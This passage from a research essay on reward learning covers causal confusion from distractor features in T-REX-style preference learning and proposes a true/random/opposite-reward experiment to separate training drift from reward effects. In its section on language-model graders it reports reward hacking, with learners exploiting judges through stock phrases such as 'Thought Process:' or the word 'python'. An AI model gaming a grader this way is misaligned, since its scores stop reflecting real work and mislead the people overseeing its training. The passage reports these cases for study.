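The experiments so far varied the learner's reward. Others keep the reward meaningful but add irrelevant features that the observer could mistake for part of it. The best-known study is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* by Tien, He and colleagues (2022). They learned rewards from comparisons between trajectories, as T-REX does, in simulated robot tasks that included reaching for a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. The observations contained distractors, features with no effect on the true reward.

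The learned rewards predicted held-out comparisons well, but new agents trained on them often performed badly. Irrelevant features, mistakes in the comparisons and missing information about the state made their performance worse. The agents reached situations that the comparisons had not covered, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

For example, let $x$ be the feature that matters and $d$ a distractor that always equals $3x$ in the training data. A linear reward $w_1 x + w_2 d$ gives the same predictions for any weights with the same value of $w_1 + 3w_2$, so the comparisons don't determine the individual weights. Gradient descent from zero makes $w_2$ three times $w_1$, because $d$ varies three times as much as $x$, and the distractor then accounts for nine tenths of every predicted difference. If a new agent can raise $d$ without raising $x$, it can collect a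 large learned reward without doing anything useful.

Missing information has a similar effect. Suppose the observer sees $x$ only through a blurred measurement, and $d$ tracks $x$ with a quarter of that measurement's error variance. The best linear estimate of $x$ then gives $d$ four times the weight of the blurred measurement. More data won't change this, because relying on $d$ improves predictions on the training distribution.

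Label noise matters because the comparisons that could tell a distractor from the true feature are often rare. Suppose $x$ and $d$ disagree in only 20 of 1,000 comparisons. With perfect labels, all 20 agree with $x$. If 40% of the labels are wrong, which is about the error rate in the worst of the T-REX games with human judges, $d$ matches at least half of the 20 labels about a quarter of the time.

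Statistics that drift during training are distractors of this kind when the labels come from time. Cleaner labels wouldn't remove them, because the labels are already accurate about time.

### Irrelevant words that earn rewards

Researchers have more recently found the same weakness in the models that grade language models. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers with a standard opening. After a learner was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were "Thought Process:". In another study, a learner trained against a model that scores individual reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when the researchers rephrased its answers, so that part of the gain had come from wording.

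Egashira and colleagues deliberately altered the checker for an arithmetic task so that it also accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. A version that accepted such answers only half the time had no such effect, because the trick no longer earned enough reward.

Egashira and colleagues' experiment rewarded the word "python" and Shao and colleagues' coin-toss run did not, yet the word became more common in both. An observer with time-ranked answers from either run would infer a reward for writing "python", and would be right only about the first. Examining the inferred reward more closely wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both learners did come to write the word more often.

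### A test with three rewards

A more decisive test would compare learners that differ only in their reward. An experimenter would train one group on the true reward, one on a random reward and one on the opposite of the true reward, with the same algorithm, starting policy and number of updates. T-REX would then infer a reward from each group's trajectories, ranked only by when they occurred in training.

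Suppose that each inferred reward is the sum of a part $D$ that comes from drift and a part $M$ that comes from the learner's actual reward. Then, for any trajectory,

$$\hat r_{\text{true}} = D + M, \qquad \hat r_{\text{random}} = D, \qquad \hat r_{\text{opposite}} = D - M.$$

Half the difference between the first and the last gives $M$, and half their sum gives $D$. This calculation doesn't use the random group, so that group provides a check. If its inferred reward doesn't match $D$, the two parts don't combine by simple addition.

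For example, suppose reflective words like "wait" add 1.0 to the inferred reward in the true group, 0.6 in the random group and 0.2 in the opposite group. Then $D$ is 0.6 and $M$ is 0.4, so drift accounts for more than half of the apparent preference for these words. If correct answers add 1.2, 0.3 and −0.6 in the same three groups, $D$ is 0.3 and $M$ is 0.9, so the reward accounts for most of the apparent preference for correct answers.

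HalfCheetah would suit a first version because the robot can run forwards or backwards and every episode has the same length. The true reward could be forward speed and the opposite reward backward speed. The random reward should average zero. If its average were positive in a task like Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, the robot would collect more reward by staying upright longer, so the total would depend on its behaviour.

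Each group needs many runs, because a single random-reward learner can develop its own habit. The experimenter should also apply the reward inferred from some random runs to checkpoints from other runs, including those trained on the true reward. If that reward puts well over half the pairs of those checkpoints in the right time order, the drift is common to all learners. Finally, new agents trained on the three inferred rewards should run forwards, go nowhere in particular and run backwards, respectively. If all three ran forwards, T-REX would have learned little about the goal.

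An opposite reward is harder to arrange with language models. In GRPO, replacing each reward $r$ with $1 - r$ reverses the sign of every advantage, so without a KL penalty, the first update on the same answers points in exactly the opposite direction. Later updates lose this symmetry because there are far more ways to get a problem wrong than right. Using questions with two plausible answers would keep the two tasks about equally hard.

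The test also cannot separate GRPO's length bias from the effect of the reward, because the bias depends on the sign of the advantage and so reverses when the reward does. The calculation would therefore attribute the bias's effect to $M$. Assigning rewards by coin toss would not reveal the bias either, because its effect would average to zero. To detect it, the experimenter would have to repeat the test with a different loss, such as Dr. GRPO.

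No published study appears to have run the whole test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* defines the three rewards needed (correct, random and inverted) for the same algorithm, but uses them to compare accuracy. Brown and colleagues inferred a reward from time order, but only for learners that had the true reward.

Shao and colleagues' scores allow a rough preview, with accuracy in place of an inferred reward. Incorrect labels only roughly approximate an opposite reward, because many of them are close to the right answer. If they are treated as opposite anyway, the average of the gains from correct rewards (29.1 points) and incorrect labels (24.1) gives a drift of 26.6 points, and half the difference gives a contribution from the reward of only 2.5. The coin-toss reward produced a gain of 21.4 points, fairly near the predicted drift. On this estimate, most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain in accuracy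 on MATH-500 would have occurred with any of these rewards.
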